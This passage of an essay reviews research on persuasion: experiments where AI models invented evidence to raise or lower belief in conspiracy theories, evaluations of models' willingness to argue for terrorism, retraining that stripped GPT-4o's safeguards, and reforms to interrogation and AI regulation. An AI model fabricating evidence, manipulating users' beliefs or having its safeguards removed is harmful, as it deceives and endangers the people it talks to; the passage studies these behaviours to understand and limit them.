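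*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which confirmed the effect in many settings and found that the resistance extends to arguments people have not rehearsed. That would matter a great deal against a persuader who keeps finding new arguments. The same paper describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating. Viewers became better at recognising manipulative content. But people can recognise pressure and still give in to it, as Danial Williams surely did when the detectives pressed him.

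Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a more active lesson. One group played the part of a language model in training by predicting words, imitating good answers and choosing between replies. They also produced persuasive messages about losing weight. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to charity, the second tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and the third recommended hotels, labelling some of them "featured".

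Among the 274 people in the analysis, the lesson reduced the odds of doing what the chatbot wanted by 42%. If half of the comparison group did so, about 37% of the trained group would. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

The chatbot that asked for money for no reason was the closest these lessons came to testing people against a persistent persuader, because people talked to it for six to ten turns before deciding whether to pay. Fewer trained people paid it, but the effect was statistically reliable only for the three chatbots combined. Among people who paid, those with training gave this chatbot less on average ($43, against $61) and gave the charity more ($72, against $63). This hints that the lesson made people more discerning and not just less generous, though the averages cover only people who gave something.

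Fan and colleagues also cite research showing that labelling a message as AI-generated does not reliably make it less persuasive. Together with the warning experiments, this suggests that knowing a persuader has a motive helps people more than knowing it is a machine.

### An AI that has to tell the truth

Developers can restrict what the AI does instead of preparing people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. In three of the four experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence and told it to persist if the person tried to change the subject.

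The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100:

| AI | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, an AI that was free to lie could raise or lower people's belief in a theory about equally well. Very large changes were more common when it argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of people who heard arguments in favour.

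Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by more than 60%, but hardly affected its success at debunking them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, after which people believed it 14.4 points less. Belief rose by 4.6 points on average across all conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the others. The conversations in which the model did not follow the instruction therefore explain a little under half of the drop, and weaker arguments explain the rest.

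This is better evidence about false claims than the earlier political experiments, which showed only that false claims were correlated with persuasion. Here the researchers made the AI more truthful, and it became less persuasive. They recruited the participants for the truthful version separately, and those participants were about 11 years younger on average. But the AI was about as good at debunking as before, so the age difference is unlikely to explain the result.

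The AI could still mislead people with accurate claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The models that made the most false claims were also not the most persuasive. About 41% of Claude's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief more.

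When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. People who talked to the model ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

The conversations were short, although the AI had instructions to persist. People could stop after two messages and send at most ten, and they sent four or five on average. The experiments show that a truthful AI is less persuasive over a few minutes, but one with unlimited time might find enough misleading facts to make up for being unable to lie.

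### Correcting a belief afterwards

Costello and colleagues did not want to leave participants with false beliefs, so they told everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have made up its evidence. These participants also talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction and ended up nearly 6 points lower than before the first conversation. The second experiment had a similar result. One person began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, reached 99% after talking to the AI, and dropped to 10% after the correction.

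People gave up the belief when they learned that the evidence was false, which suggests that the belief had depended on the evidence. False beliefs from an interrogation can last much longer, as they did for the two people in Beatrice who still remembered a murder they had not committed. But they had years to rehearse the story, while the correction in this experiment came within minutes and from a source that had read the whole conversation. Few people misled at home would get such help, and their chatbot could still argue against the correction. Participants also gave their last rating straight after the correction, so its effect may fade later, as the effect of persuasion does.

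People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When it argued for a theory, that share rose by at most 9 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant. People believed the theory more after these conversations but were reluctant to say so, perhaps because they worried about their reputations, whereas people in studies of pressure often say things they do not believe.

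### Models that refuse

A model that refuses to argue for a harmful position cannot wear people down with it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. The test instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless opinions about cake to support for terrorism. Another model judges whether each message attempts to persuade. The test measures willingness rather than success, because trying to persuade real people to support terrorism would be unethical.

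GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with 100 seriously harmful acts, but it tried to persuade someone else to commit them in 59 cases when Kowal and colleagues told it to. Its developers had apparently taught it not to help with such acts without teaching it not to recommend them. FAR.AI, the research organisation which ran the test, told the companies about the results. It reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro then made far fewer attempts.

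The improvement did not last at every company. In February, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the harmful topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 35% of them and the newer Gemini 3 Pro on almost all, although Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to about 25% when it was set to reason for longer.

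Refusing to argue for violence also says little about other subjects. Inspect Evals' *APE* reports a repeat of the test in March 2026 on three models from 2025, with a single message from each:

| Model | Tried to persuade on harmful topics | Tried to persuade on conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 79% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 13% |

When Begmuratov ran the test on four open-weight models, which anyone can download, they argued for conspiracy theories between 85% and 100% of the time. Determined users can also remove a model's safeguards. After Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests, it refused at most 3% of each type.

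When conversations were extended to ten turns, GPT-4o and a small Llama model tried to persuade less and less often. They drifted onto other subjects or started flattering the user. Models don't get tired, but they can still fail to persist. Those that can stay on task for longer may not drift in the same way.

The test covers only models instructed to persuade, whereas the chatbots in the delusional spirals mostly went along with what users already thought. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a test from the Christchurch Call Foundation that comes closer to those cases. The foundation's researchers presented 11 chatbots with users who were exploring extremist ideas or airing grievances. Human judges then decided by majority vote whether each chatbot had handled the conversation safely, including whether it had encouraged the user's ideology.

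### Changing the interrogation

A time limit on questioning is the reform aimed most directly at persistence. Kassin and colleagues propose that detectives should need a supervisor's permission to continue past a set time, and again at regular intervals, with waiting and breaks counted. They offer no results from police forces that have tried this. Even if a limit worked, it would not prove that long questioning wears people down, because the total risk of giving in would grow with time even if the risk in each hour stayed the same.

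Researchers know more about recording interrogations. In one experiment, 61 police investigators questioned mock suspects, half of whom were guilty. Investigators who knew they were being recorded played down the offence less, a tactic called minimisation, and suspects thought these investigators were trying less hard to get a confession. Minimisation tripled the rate of false confessions in the cheating experiment, so recording should protect innocent people by discouraging its use.

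A team led by Kassin tested some police officers' worry that a camera will also silence guilty suspects. The team studied 122 real suspects and told a random group of them that the police were recording. None of that group refused to continue, and they confessed about as often as the others. The camera has to show the detective as well, because people who see only the suspect tend to underestimate the pressure.

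Police may not lie to suspects about evidence in England, Germany, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and several other countries. Ten American states have banned some or all lying to minors since 2021. These bans make sense because a false witness in the computer-crash experiment made people much more likely to confess and to believe they had caused the crash. Researchers could also measure what persistence achieves without deception by comparing similar interrogations before and after a ban. Several of the countries with bans have had false confessions, but some of those cases may be older than the bans.

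Britain, Norway, Australia and New Zealand have adopted an interviewing method called PEACE, in which the interviewer builds rapport, asks open questions and tests the answers against the evidence. Kassin and colleagues conclude from research on this kind of interviewing that it produces more information and far fewer false confessions. Interviewers can still persist in asking for a fuller account, but they don't demand a particular answer. Because the method changes several things at once, its success doesn't show which change matters most.

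Police can also protect innocent people by not interrogating them. In the cheating experiment, 43% of innocent students confessed when the questioner used both minimisation and a deal. At that rate, if police used those tactics on 100 suspects and half were innocent, they would get more than 20 false confessions. If they waited for better evidence, so that only ten of the 100 were innocent, they would get about four.

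Telling suspects that they can remain silent seems to help much less. American police must give this warning before questioning someone in custody, but Kassin and colleagues conclude that it does not adequately protect people. They cite a study of 293 versions of the warning written for young suspects, in which 86% of the forms asked the suspect to give up their rights and very few asked whether they wanted to use them. A right to stop the questioning is of little use to someone who must insist on it alone with a detective, so Kassin and colleagues want a lawyer in the room for young and vulnerable suspects, which would also end their isolation.

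### Time to reconsider a purchase

Consumer law lets people cancel some purchases after agreeing to them. In the United States, buyers can cancel many door-to-door sales within three business days. In the European Union, they generally have 14 days to withdraw from a purchase made online, by phone or on the doorstep.

A cooling-off period should help people who agreed only to get rid of the seller, because they can cancel once the seller has gone. It helps less when people believed a false claim about the product, since they have no reason to cancel until they learn it was false. Buyers also have to make the effort to cancel, and the seller can call again during the period. A low cancellation rate could therefore mean that buyers were happy, that they forgot to cancel, or that the seller was still persuading them.

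### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has, since February 2025, banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm to someone or is reasonably likely to.

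Akbulut and colleagues separately measure how often an AI uses manipulative tactics and whether people change as a result. In their policy conversations, an AI instructed to manipulate used such tactics far more often but was not significantly more persuasive. Evidence that an AI used these tactics is therefore not enough to show that they changed anyone's decision.

This rule does not clearly cover persistence. A chatbot that kept asking for a donation, without lying or hiding anything, might not count as manipulative. A companion app that pretends to grab a user who tries to leave is easier to call manipulative, but an extra minute of chat is hardly significant harm. Hundreds of hours of conversation can do much more serious harm, and the Act's preamble recognises that harm may build up over time. But it would be hard to prove that a manipulative technique had caused the user's decisions,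 especially if the chatbot had mostly agreed with the user's own ideas.
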